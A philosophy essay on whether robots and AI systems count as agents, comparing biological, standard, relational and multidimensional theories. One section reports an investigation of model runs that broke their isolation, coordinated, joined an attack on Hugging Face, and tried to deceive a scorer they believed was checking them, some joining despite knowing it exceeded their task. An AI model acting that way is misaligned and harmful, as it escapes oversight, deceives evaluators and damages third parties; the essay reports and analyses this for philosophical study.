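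Latour is harder to place because it is unclear whether actor-network theory is a theory of agency or only a method. He says that the man and the gun have no essences, but this doesn't rule out a general account of actants. *Working with Substance* describes actor-network theory as a scheme in which things have no inherent qualities and are effects of networks, which sounds like a very general theory. But Latour also says that it is no more a theory of action than cartography is a theory of the shape of coastlines. On this view, it is a method for recording whatever researchers find. In a later talk, he listed "actor", "network" and "theory" among the things wrong with its name. If it is only a method, it doesn't compete with a theory of agency or support anti-essentialism.

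### Agents and other causes

Critics object that relational views cannot distinguish agents from other causes. A flood makes a difference to the people who flee from it, so it is an actant. Latour's test is also circular, because it identifies agents by their effects on other agents. Krasmann suggests that agency may involve a force with a direction, which an observer can recognise by its effects, but this does not solve the problem because a flood has a direction too.

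Defenders of agency as impact have tried to exclude some causes. They say an asteroid that hits a planet in another galaxy is not an agent, because it has no influence on anybody's life. But an asteroid about to hit the Earth would be an agent as soon as people started to prepare for it, while an alien hermit who spends her life reflecting on her solitude would not be one, because nobody on Earth has any dealings with her. Both verdicts are wrong, because the asteroid does nothing new when astronomers notice it, and the hermit is doing something even if nobody ever finds out.

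Relational theorists can reply that they don't want to decide in advance which causes are agents. For Latour, the important differences are between the many ways something can take part in an action, such as by allowing, encouraging or blocking it. A researcher who first divides the world into agents and mere causes may overlook what a fence does. Defenders of agency as impact similarly distinguish six ways of having an impact: setting goals, sensing, evaluating information, acting, designing and regulating. A flood has an impact only by acting, in a sense that requires no intention, while a commander can also set goals for other people.

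This is a reasonable defence of the method, since one can study what fences and floods contribute without first deciding whether they are agents. As a theory of agency, though, it doesn't explain how the commander differs from a flood. Defenders of agency as impact describe setting a goal as forming an intention for others to carry out, and a flood cannot form an intention, however many people it affects. To explain why the commander can, they need an account of what is going on in the commander.

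Timaite and Castelle can exclude the flood more easily because nobody seriously holds it accountable, although people have sometimes acted as if they held natural forces accountable. The Persian king Xerxes reportedly ordered his men to whip the sea after a storm destroyed his bridge. Xerxes seems to have been wrong about the sea, because it could not understand the punishment or answer for what it had done. If so, being accountable requires some abilities of one's own, and agency cannot consist only of relations with other people.

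## How the theories classify robots and AI systems

If accountability requires abilities of one's own, it matters which abilities machines have. The table shows how the main theories classify a thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a house and recharges itself, a language model that answers one question, and a language model that runs for hours with tools such as a web browser. It leaves out Russell and Norvig's definition, which counts all four as agents.

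| Theory | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Language model, one prompt | Language model, hours with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory of action | No: it has no beliefs or desires | Disputed: its map may not be a belief | Disputed: it may have no beliefs or desires | Disputed, but beliefs and goals explain much of what it does |
| Biological theory | No: nothing is at stake for it | No: it does not maintain its own body | No: it does not maintain itself | No, for the same reason |
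| Orseau and colleagues' comparison | Undecided: a rule predicts it as well as a goal does | Probably: a goal predicts its routes better than a simple rule | Undecided: one answer is little evidence | Probably: one goal explains many different actions |
| Kenton and colleagues' test | Only together with its designers | Only if it learns what its actions do | Depends on what counts as adapting | Probably, since it finds out what its actions do |
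| Dung's dimensions | Borderline | Yes, at a low level | Yes, but with no autonomy or efficacy | Yes, with much more efficacy and planning |

Even the thermostat's classification is not entirely settled. Dennett is willing to ascribe simple beliefs to it, but Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, uses it to illustrate what Dennett calls the design stance, which means predicting what a thing will do from its purpose, without ascribing beliefs.

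Under the standard theory, whether the robot vacuum cleaner is an agent depends on whether its map counts as a belief and the charger marked on the map counts as a desire. Davidson would say they do not, because the robot has no language. List does not require language, and the robot seems to meet his conditions, though he is inclined to call floor cleaners tools.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason to deny that such a robot is an agent. Their account resembles Dung's but has seven dimensions: representing the environment, having goals, assigning values to possible actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-activated light switch has hardly any of these. Their vacuum cleaner learns a map by wandering at random, starts up now and then to check for dust, and turns itself off when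 there is little left. They compare it to a sponge larva, which cannot plan but can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a coral reef. The larva uses information to get there, unlike a grain of sand that a current carries along the same path.

Kenton and colleagues' test is hard to apply to a language model. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed during use, so the model might be an agent only together with its training, like the thermostat with its designers. But if a user asks for the quickest way to the station and adds that the bridge is closed, the model might recommend another road. This could be a change of policy or the same policy applied to a new input. Abel and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity in the word "adaptive".

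### Robots and metabolism

According to the biological theories, even a clever robot has no goals of its own. Meincke, whom Wong quotes, sets out a version of this argument from Moreno and Arantza Etxeberria. In complex animals, the nervous system guides behaviour in ways that serve the metabolism, and this makes an animal's goals its own. A robot's controller may perform some functions of a nervous system, but it has no metabolism to serve.

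The vacuum cleaner stops if it fails to reach its charger, but it will run again if its owner plugs it in a month later. A bacterium that has fallen apart for lack of energy will not recover when somebody adds sugar, so the vacuum cleaner's dependence on its battery is not a counterexample.

A body that senses and moves is therefore not enough. Guckelsberger and Salge explain in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that the enactive approach, which grew out of the same biological ideas, also requires an intrinsic value function, meaning a standard of better and worse that comes from the robot and not from its programmer.

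Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, accepts that the argument brings out important differences between organisms and existing robots. But she thinks it is too strong, because neither the evidence nor the concept of agency justifies moving from agency as we know it to agency as it could be. One reason someone might agree is that all known organisms are related, so although they all metabolise, they are a poor sample of possible agents. Another is that an agent without a metabolism does not seem to be a contradiction in terms.

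A biological theorist can reply that the argument is based on metabolism explaining where an agent's goals come from, not on a survey of known agents. On this view, a critic ought to suggest another possible explanation for those goals.

Guckelsberger and Salge suggest empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's possible actions can affect what it will sense later. A robot vacuum cleaner that tried to keep its empowerment high would avoid getting wedged under the sofa, where its actions would have little effect on what it sensed. The programmer would not have to list the situations that are bad for the robot, because they would follow from its body and surroundings. But the programmer would still have to make the robot seek empowerment. It is unclear whether this matters, since animals did not choose the basic drives that evolution gave them either.

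*The Problem of Meaning* discusses a different proposal, that goals could come from self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving. A footpath across a field works a bit like this, because people walk where the grass is worn and their walking keeps it worn. A robot whose habits sustained one another might have something to maintain even if its body needed no upkeep.

If either proposal worked, some future robot could be an agent under a broadly biological theory. An ordinary vacuum cleaner still would not be an agent, because it has no intrinsic standard of value and no network of habits that it must maintain.

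### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test ChatGPT against the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed. They conclude that ChatGPT fails two and only partly meets the other, so it is not an autonomous agent.

ChatGPT is not an individual in the required sense because it does not produce or maintain itself. It is even hard to say what the individual would be. One candidate is the set of operations that turns input into output, and another is the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

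ChatGPT also has no norms of its own. A bad answer does not threaten its existence, and the measure of error that engineers use to train it comes from outside the system. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that its behaviour has the structure of purposeful behaviour, because it learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes. But they think it does not care whether it achieves anything. As evidence, they point out that it can find mistakes in its answers when a user asks it to, but never notices them unprompted.

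The remaining condition is that an agent must be the source of its interaction with its environment. A prompt sets ChatGPT going, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to something rolling downhill. However, each piece of text the model produces becomes part of its next input, so the model can change its own course. Engineers strengthen this effect by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models to interact with. Without these additions, the model is like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide him.

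Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call ChatGPT an automaton, or "a library-that-talks", rather than an agent, but they recognise that this verdict depends on their theory. Some philosophers think that having a mind consists in drawing inferences from representations of the world. A woman who reads that it will rain infers that she should take an umbrella. A language model can draw the same inference, although it has to tell someone else to take the umbrella. Barandiaran and Almendros say that on this view it is difficult to deny that language models are agents.

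Dung also counts a language model without tools as an agent, since he thinks its behavior is best predicted by ascribing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But he thinks it has no autonomy or efficacy. Efficacy, which requires affecting the world without someone else's help, is different from influence. *Agency from a causal perspective* notes that a model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of people. If millions of people followed its advice, it could change the world considerably and still have no efficacy in Dung's sense.

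### Rewards and reasons

Patrick Butlin thinks that how a program learns helps show whether it is an agent. In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers, such as labelled photographs, and adjusts itself until its answers match. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and receives rewards. Both kinds of program learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, which is enough to meet Dretske's criteria for agency.

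Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, their value as a means to something else. For example, a program learning to run through a maze can learn to take a turn that earns no reward itself but leads to one later, whereas a program that labels photographs does not learn to choose a label for what it will lead to.

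In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes the stronger claim that programs act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead. Such a program represents what would follow from each action and how good the result would be. For example, a chess program might sacrifice a bishop because it has calculated that it can then capture the queen. Butlin holds that programs like this act on "facts which count in favour of their actions", given their goals.

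Dung replies that this is only an advanced form of goal-directedness. When a woman reaches for a glass, her brain calculates how her hand should move, but she has no access to the calculation and it would be odd to call the results her reasons. Similarly, something in the chess program could represent a fact that favours a move without that fact being a reason for the program. For Dung, acting for reasons also requires the ability to reflect on them. He and Butlin could agree about everything the chess program does, so their disagreement is partly about how much "acting for reasons" should require.

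A language model first learns to predict text, and engineers then usually train it further with rewards. For Butlin, learning to predict text would presumably not make the model an agent, but training it with rewards could. Two models might then answer a question in exactly the same words although only one of them was an agent, and an observer who saw only the answers could not tell which.

### Architecture and behaviour

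Wong points out that philosophers of action have tended to ask which of a person's movements are actions, taking for granted that the person is an agent. With a machine, the first question is whether it can act at all. An output that an AI system has learned to produce differs from one caused by a faulty circuit, but this difference does not show that the learned output is an action.

Researchers can investigate whether a machine is an agent by looking for a suitable mechanism inside it, as a physiologist would, or by watching what it does, as a field biologist would. Wong thinks that people who look inside may assume every agent must be built like the agents they already know, while people who only watch see agency too readily, even in simple shapes moving around a screen. He therefore recommends combining the two methods. He thinks we would stop calling a system an agent if we found that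 nothing inside it could plausibly support agency, however convincing its behaviour was.

Wong applies this to ChatGPT. In one experiment he reports, judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, and took real humans for human 67 per cent of the time. ChatGPT's training with rewards also suggests that it has goals in some sense. But it did poorly on visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. In people and other intelligent animals, impressive general abilities rest on more specific ones, so Wong considers this mismatch a reason for doubt.

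His article appeared in January 2025 and relies on results from 2024 and earlier. Barandiaran and Almendros report that rapid progress led the designers of the best-known set of puzzles to replace it with a harder set in March 2025 and release an even harder one that July. The poor scores are therefore no longer good evidence, but the advice to look at both architecture and behaviour does not depend on them.

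### What tool-using models do now

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of runs of its models to work on computer security tests, some of which were accidentally impossible. The runs were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated these events for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and describe them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

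They studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). This was far too much to read, so they used AI systems for most of the analysis, and they warn that these systems made mistakes. Their broad findings are more reliable than the individual anecdotes.

One run assigned work to others from 9 to 11 July, and some of those runs passed parts of it on. The runs developed signals for putting a task on hold or vetoing it. Some risked failing their own tests to get information for the other runs.

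Automated systems had worked unattended for long periods before the July runs. *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (van Lier, 2023) describes laboratories where a program chooses experiments and robots carry them out, often for days without human help. Those laboratories mainly did routine work, whereas the systems in the July runs repeatedly changed their plans and invented ways of working together.

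The evidence clearly raises Dung's score for efficacy, because these runs entered a real company's computers rather than just giving a person text to act on. It is less clear how high the new score should be. Dung gives game-playing programs a low score because they affect only a virtual world, and he reserves the highest for systems that act on the physical world unaided. An attack on a company's servers happens through software but has real consequences.

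The model's autonomy should probably be rated higher too. Dung counts a game-playing program as minimally autonomous because it keeps acting without further prompting once somebody starts it. By the same standard, a model that works for days after one instruction is at least minimally autonomous, even though OpenAI had to start the runs, much as a user has to prompt a chatbot. The bacterium would then lose the clearest advantage it seemed to have over a tool-using model.

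Whether AI systems count as agents on the standard theory remains disputed, but the case that they have beliefs and desires is now stronger. Many runs had worked out the code they needed to pass their tests but did not simply submit it, because they thought an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had set up no such check, and Wijk and colleagues think the code would have been accepted. A desire to pass and a false belief about the scorer explain very naturally why the runs spent days looking for ways to deceive it. The actual scorer does not explain this, since it would have let them through. A critic can still say that the runs only behaved as if they had beliefs, but would then need to explain what a real belief would add.

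The episode also counts against some earlier reasons for denying that AI systems are agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argued that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within the rigid boundaries of objectives people have programmed. But in many of these runs, the system recognised that the attack was outside its task and joined it anyway. One could reply that training had given these systems a deeper objective, to get a passing score, and that they never departed from it. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton agree that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, and that the agents are free mainly to choose the steps. This limits their agency but hardly removes it, since an employee whose manager sets all her goals is still an agent.

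In one run, a model noticed unprompted that it had exposed itself to information that might disqualify it, and it looked for a way to limit the damage. This is evidence against Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that models never notice their own mistakes unprompted, but it does not affect their main argument. The standard the model had failed to meet came from a test, and the model was not struggling to keep itself in existence. The biological theory therefore still does not classify it as an agent, and greater ability alone would not change that.

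Wong's method requires evidence about mechanisms as well as behaviour. Wijk and colleagues learned a great deal about behaviour in the runs but much less about the mechanisms that produced it. They could read the written reasoning from the runs, but they could not experiment on the main model, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it was trained.

### One agent or 1,200

Wijk and colleagues count each run as an agent when they say that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages. About 95 per cent of these runs used one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who identified an agent with its weights would count about two agents, while someone who thought the whole group was the agent might count only one.

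The weights could be the agent because they store the model's abilities and keep them when nobody is using it, much as a person under anaesthetic keeps hers. But identical twins share their genes and are still two people, because each has her own experiences and does different things. The runs also learned different things, asked one another questions and sometimes got into conflicts. At least one refused to take part because it thought the attack was malicious, and a reader of the version on LessWrong, an online forum, asked for its name so that people could honour it. That run very probably had the same weights as hundreds that joined in. If the weights were the agent, the same agent would have both refused to join the attack and carried it out.

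Counting runs is therefore more natural, but a run does not have clear boundaries either. Technical resets sometimes returned a run's memory to an earlier state, so it could find messages it had sent but no longer remembered. A person who loses her memory is still the same person, at least partly because she has the same body, but it is unclear what plays this role for a run. Another run took over the work of the one that had started the message board. It had the same test and probably the same weights, but it chose a new name to avoid confusion with its predecessor. Its separate history seems to have made it a different agent.

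The group is a weaker candidate for agency. The runs called themselves a collective, divided up the work and made sacrifices for one another. Striking workers do all this too, but List does not count them as a group agent. He thinks a group agent needs beliefs and goals of its own, which usually requires a procedure for forming them. The vetoes and assignments were the beginnings of such a procedure, but the runs also duplicated one another's work and did not always coordinate. Kenton and colleagues' method might still count the runs as one agent, because they shared a goal.

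METR had good reason to count runs, because it wanted to know who had done what. An engineer trying to correct the behaviour might care more about the weights, since changing them would affect every later run. These different interests do not by themselves show that agency has no nature. A forester and a geneticist may count different numbers of trees in an aspen grove, because its trunks can grow from a single root system, and still agree about what a tree is.

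### When the marks of agency come apart

Dung observes that goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy are of little use for telling animals apart, since every living thing has at least a little of each, but they help distinguish machines, which can have one without another. A chess program pursues checkmate but has to wait for its opponent's moves and needs someone to move the pieces. A language model without tools can plan a long journey but cannot carry out any of the plan.

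An anti-essentialist can argue that this shows agency never had a single nature. Until the late twentieth century, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Now one woman can provide the egg and another can carry the child. If someone knows this and still asks which woman is really the mother, there may be no further fact to discover. A lawyer and a doctor can each choose the answer that suits their purpose. Similarly, "agent" may have seemed to name one thing only because the marks of agency had always occurred together.

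A defender of a general theory can reply that machines have only part of what makes something an agent. Birds still have something in common even though penguins can't fly, because flight is typical of birds but isn't what makes them birds. Zoologists can be confident of this because they know that birds share an ancestor, which explains why feathers, egg-laying and flight usually go together and why one of them can disappear.

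Deciding between these views depends on why the marks of agency occur together in animals, so the fact that they can separate does not settle the question. If the biological theory is right, the marks have a common source: an organism must maintain itself, and this is why it has goals, starts moving and affects its surroundings. A machine that had some of the marks without this source would then resemble an agent without being one. It would not even have part of agency, unless self-maintenance itself came in parts.

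But natural selection could have brought separate abilities together. An animal that could plan but not move would starve, and one that moved without a goal would do little better. On this explanation, the marks occur together in animals because each is of little use without the others, not because a single property produces them all. Engineers can build a machine with only some of the marks because they can keep it running even if it can't sustain itself.

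Chai and Railton take a position between these two. They call their seven capacities a connected "functional kind" because together the capacities let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. If they are right, a system that has some of the capacities should gain a lot from acquiring the others. The history of language models fits this fairly well. Engineers started with a program that produced text, and when they wanted it to complete tasks, they added memory, planning, tools and ways of checking its work. This is weak evidence, however, because the engineers knew how people complete tasks and may have copied them.

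Better evidence would come from changing one ability and seeing what happened to the rest. If training a model to plan further ahead also made it start more activities by itself and defend its goals against interference, without being trained to, this would suggest a common source. If each ability could be strengthened or weakened without affecting the others, the anti-essentialist's explanation would be more plausible. The models in the July runs developed ways of cooperating that nobody had asked for, but this may have come from their training rather than a common source, since one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

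Dung's theory can accept any of these results, because it requires only minimal goal-directedness. A machine that lacks autonomy or efficacy can still be fully an agent, just as a penguin is fully a bird even though it can't fly. But then a bacterium seeking sugar and a language model predicting text must have goals in the same sense, which a biological theorist denies.

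## Whether "technical agent" has a stable meaning without a general theory

A biological theorist can say that people who call a language model an agent are mistaken. An anti-essentialist about agency can say this only relative to some purpose, because on that view the criteria for agency are all local, and the model may meet some but not others. The term "technical agent" means an artefact, or a combination of a person and an artefact, that people count as an agent. If people use different criteria, it seems unclear what the term refers to.

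### The objection

Imagine a hospital robot that delivers medicines. An engineer who wants to know whether it can cope with blocked corridors may call it an agent because it looks for another route. The hospital's lawyer, who wants to know who accepted a delivery on the hospital's behalf, may deny that the robot is an agent because it has no authority to accept anything. One could build an objection on cases like this:

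1. There is no general theory of agency, only local criteria, each suited to one kind of case or purpose.
2. Two local criteria can give opposite verdicts on the same machine.
3. If there are only local criteria, nothing else determines which verdict is right.
4. So a machine can be an agent for one purpose and not for another, with no further fact about whether it is an agent.
5. A term has a stable meaning only if it picks out the same class of things for every purpose.
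6. So "technical agent" has no stable meaning.

An anti-essentialist can hardly avoid step 4, but step 5 is doubtful. A woman who works abroad may be a resident of her home town for tax purposes but not for parking permits. The tax office and the town council define "resident" differently, and nobody thinks the word is meaningless as a result. Admittedly, both definitions relate to living in a place, which explains why the two offices use the same word. Local criteria of agency may have less in common.

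Whether or not step 5 is true, the lack of a single class might cause three separate problems. Verdicts might change with the context, comparisons between systems might stop making sense, and people might apply conclusions about one meaning of "agent" to another. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

### Software agents in the 1990s

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" for decades without agreeing on a definition, so their experience is some evidence of how much harm the lack of one does. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 survey, *Intelligent Agents*, reports a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question of what an agent is embarrasses people who build agents, just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings thought the disagreement hardly mattered as long as people were building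 useful programs, but they warned that "agent" could become a "noise term" if nobody discussed the question.

Wooldridge and Jennings also show that a system isn't an agent just because it can be described in terms of beliefs and desires. One can describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless to anyone who knows how a switch works. They therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems that are most conveniently described in this way, and ask whether an agent needs anything more. They quote a thesis by Shardlow, who searched cognitive science for a unifying concept behind agency and concluded that if there is something more, "it admits no unified account within cognitive science".

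Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of an agent and repeatedly asked whether an ordinary payroll program would qualify. IBM, for example, defined intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for someone "with some degree of independence or autonomy". They wondered whether this would include a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month. Another definition required agents to hold dialogues and negotiate, and had almost nothing in common with the seven before it. A third required agents to act in the real world, which excluded all software. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition grew out of the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that this was true of their own.

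Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it will sense later. A thermostat and a bacterium both meet this definition. A payroll program does not, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might qualify.

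Franklin and Graesser attempted a general theory that would capture the essence of agency. But they thought it produced a class of agents too large to be useful, and recommended adding requirements for different purposes. A researcher might study only agents that learn, or only those that can move from one computer to another. They expected researchers to rely on these narrower criteria, much as mathematicians define a very broad class of spaces and then prove most of their theorems about narrower ones.

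Engineers went on to build many useful agents without settling the question, which partly supports Wooldridge and Jennings's relaxed attitude. But the range of things people call agents has grown. According to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), it now runs from systems that answer a single prompt to customer support systems that work through many steps.

### Verdicts that change with the context

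A criterion can be strict even if it holds for only one purpose, like the five-element test in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. Assessors score each system from its specification and record, and divide those that pass by whether they have an explicit mandate. A coding program that uses tools counts as a delegated agent because it has one. People may dispute the choice of elements, but the test is still meant to give a definite answer, just as a voting age does even though legislators could have chosen a different one.

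Biologists manage with several concepts of species. Many define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another, but bacteria reproduce by dividing, so microbiologists compare DNA instead. Two biologists using different concepts can count different numbers of species in the same forest, and both counts can be careful and repeatable.

However, the comparison with species does not clearly favour anti-essentialism. Some biologists think the various species concepts are different ways of detecting lineages that evolve separately. If they are right, the concepts work well together because something general underlies them. Scientists can do their work before anyone settles whether this is so, but it remains open whether they could if nothing general underlay the concepts.

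A general definition doesn't guarantee a fixed answer about whether something is an agent, either. Franklin and Graesser say that something is an agent only with respect to some environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light. The robot's status therefore changes whenever someone turns off the light, even though the definition stays the same. This is hard to accept if agency is a capacity, because a person under anaesthetic senses nothing and is still an agent.

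Rival general theories also conflict. A language model running for hours with tools is an agent on Dung's account but not on the biological theory. Someone who raises the objection can answer that at most one of these theories is true, so their conflict shows that somebody has made a mistake, whereas local criteria can conflict when nobody has. This difference is real, but it does not help a hospital that has to decide now what to do about its robot, since nobody has shown which theory is mistaken.

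The conflict between local criteria is also less serious than it looks. Once the engineer says that the robot can find its own way to a goal, and the lawyer says that it cannot bind the hospital, they have nothing left to disagree about. If Walden is right that people will always dispute what agency is, the two may still argue about what should be called an agent, but each can understand and check the other's claim. Stating the criterion therefore removes most of the harm of changing verdicts.

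### Comparisons between systems

Comparisons between agents are harder to justify when researchers use the term differently. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, by Brinnae Bent, describes two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agent" in the title. In one, a hierarchy of language models makes medical decisions. In the other, programs learn by trial and error to play hide and seek and find treasure. Bent adds that researchers have built competing sets of tests for AI agents, each reflecting its creators' assumptions about what an agent is. One set may measure how well a system plans and another how well it uses tools, so comparing scores across the two would not show which system is the better agent.

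A profile avoids this problem by scoring each ability separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give four systems the following scores, on scales from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

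Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want oversight to match the profile. An occasional review might be enough for a system that automates a single task, but a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. A system with simple goals is fairly easy to check by comparing its output with its instructions, but one that balances many goals over a long period is much harder to check. A regulator can do all this without deciding whether the car has anything like a human belief about the road, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say explicitly that their account doesn't require this.

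Even so, Dung's rule for comparing profiles ranks only three of the six possible pairs of systems. Claude has more agency than both ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the car has more than AlphaGo. Claude and the car, for example, can't be ranked because the car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

Comparisons can also go wrong when two profiles use the same word for different properties. For Dung, a language model without tools has no efficacy and a game-playing program has a little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score ChatGPT-3.5 higher for efficacy than AlphaGo, because its answers can influence what people do, while AlphaGo can only affect a game. The two accounts therefore rank chatbots and game-playing programs in opposite orders, though neither is mistaken about the programs. Dung measures whether a system can act without help, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure how much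 its actions could matter.

Stating the criterion shows that such scores are not comparable. To compare systems that different people have assessed, someone has to reassess them by a single standard. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a system may need reassessing anyway when engineers give it memory or new tools, and ask at what point it becomes a different agent.

Doing without a general theory has a real but limited drawback. The question "Which of these is more of an agent?" often has no answer, just as there may be no answer to which of two cities is bigger if one has more people and the other covers more land. We can still compare agents on particular features, as we can compare the cities' populations. A general theory would do better only if it included a single scale of agency, and Dung's theory does not.

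### Agents in software and agents in law

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a system that uses a web browser to order groceries and book restaurants. OpenAI called it an agent. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of somebody else, called the principal, as an estate agent does when selling a house. Franklin and Graesser had already noticed that "agent" can mean either something that acts or something that acts for another, and argued that acting for another requires being able to act. Something can also act without acting on anyone's behalf, as a bacterium does.

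Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes an authoritative American definition of legal agency, which arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and under her control, and the other person consents. OpenAI's use of the word "agent" for Operator doesn't establish that Operator is an agent in this sense, because someone would first have to show that it is a person who can consent.

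Kolt uses the law and economics of delegation, rather than the shared word "agent", to identify problems that are likely to arise whenever someone hands over a task. Suppose a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user may not know what the agent is doing, and it is unclear whether the agent may use any website, when it should ask for consent, or whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. A person who hired a human trader would face similar questions.

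Kolt also discusses the comparison's limits. Employers influence human agents by paying them for good results and monitoring their work. These methods may not work on systems that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt's approach is a reasonable way to apply ideas from one meaning of "agent" to another, because it checks which features of the human case are present in the new one.

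### Responsibility and moral status

People are less careful with other inferences. Suppose a travel company's booking program sends a customer to San José in California instead of San José in Costa Rica. The company refuses a refund, arguing that the program is an agent and agents are responsible for what they do, so the program is responsible and the company is not. The program may well be an agent in the sense that it plans and uses tools, but the claim that agents are responsible for what they do is plausible only for agents who can understand what they owe other people.

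*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes several notions that this argument conflates. A basic agent pursues goals and adjusts to its surroundings, as a bacterium does. An autonomous agent can also set its own goals, choose between worthwhile options, and reflect critically on its values. A moral agent can guide its behaviour by moral requirements, and deserves blame if it violates them without an excuse. A moral patient is something to which others have moral duties.

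One of their examples is a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts purposefully but does not deserve blame, because it is not a moral agent. It is still a moral patient, since it would be wrong to torture it for fun. Barandiaran and colleagues, Frankfurt and Dung would presumably all agree that the bear is an agent. So agency does not imply responsibility, even when everyone uses "agent" in the same sense, and a general theory that covered bears would not change that.

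Philosophers commonly assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues suggest that machines could be exceptions. They imagine a toaster that burns people's hands, and a second with a light that its designers added to warn people when it is hot. Neither is a moral agent. A third toaster turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. They think a system that could reason like this about a wide range of new situations might be a moral agent in a limited sense, even if it were not conscious.

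But they also think that being a moral patient plausibly requires consciousness, because a moral patient's interests must be able to go well or badly from its own point of view. An unconscious machine could then have duties without anyone having duties to it. They acknowledge that both halves of this argument can be challenged. Some philosophers hold that moral deliberation itself requires consciousness, and others think that people have duties to ecosystems, which are not conscious. Even so, the argument shows that responsibility and moral status are separate questions.

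Dung is similarly cautious about moving from agency to moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. Most philosophers hold that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, but several have suggested that some kind of agency might be enough without it. Dung does not commit himself to this suggestion. He thinks a being without goals could not have moral status on the basis of agency, because it would have no interests of the relevant kind. But he also thinks having goals in the minimal sense is not enough, since the goals may not matter to the being in a morally relevant way.

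More demanding abilities could make a moral difference. Destroying a system that plans far ahead would frustrate its long-term goals, which might bear on whether destroying it is wrong. But if its goals do not matter morally, the fact that they are long-term does not change that. Dung finds the ability to reflect on one's interests more promising, because a being that considers an interest and endorses it may come to care about it by doing so. Defenders of sentience would dispute whether caring in this sense is possible or important without any feeling.

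This approach makes disagreements about the word "agent" less important. Dung counts ChatGPT as a minimal agent, while Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. Yet neither account implies that people owe ChatGPT anything, because Formosa and colleagues think it lacks consciousness and Dung thinks that having minimal goals is not enough to be owed something.

### From agents to maximisers

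Arguments about the dangers of AI sometimes move from "agent" to "rational maximiser". An agent in the ordinary sense pursues various goals, often inconsistently. A rational maximiser ranks all possible outcomes on one scale and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. A powerful maximiser could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless, because money and influence are useful for almost any goal. If all capable agents must be maximisers, then any capable AI agent is dangerous in this way, and people, with their muddled goals, are only imperfect agents.

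The usual argument that agents must be maximisers is that others could exploit them if they were not. Suppose a woman prefers apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples. She has a pear, and pays a penny to swap it for an apple. She pays another to swap the apple for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for a pear. She now has a pear again and is three pence poorer.

This shows that some inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off, but not that an agent must rank everything. Suppose a nurse is wondering whether to become a teacher. She would rather be a well-paid nurse than a badly paid one, but she has no preference between teaching and nursing at either salary. If she accepted every swap she had no objection to, she might go from well-paid nursing to teaching, and then to badly paid nursing. She can avoid this by refusing to leave her current job for one she does not prefer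 to it. Someone could still describe her as maximising something, but almost any behaviour, including the rock's, fits that description.

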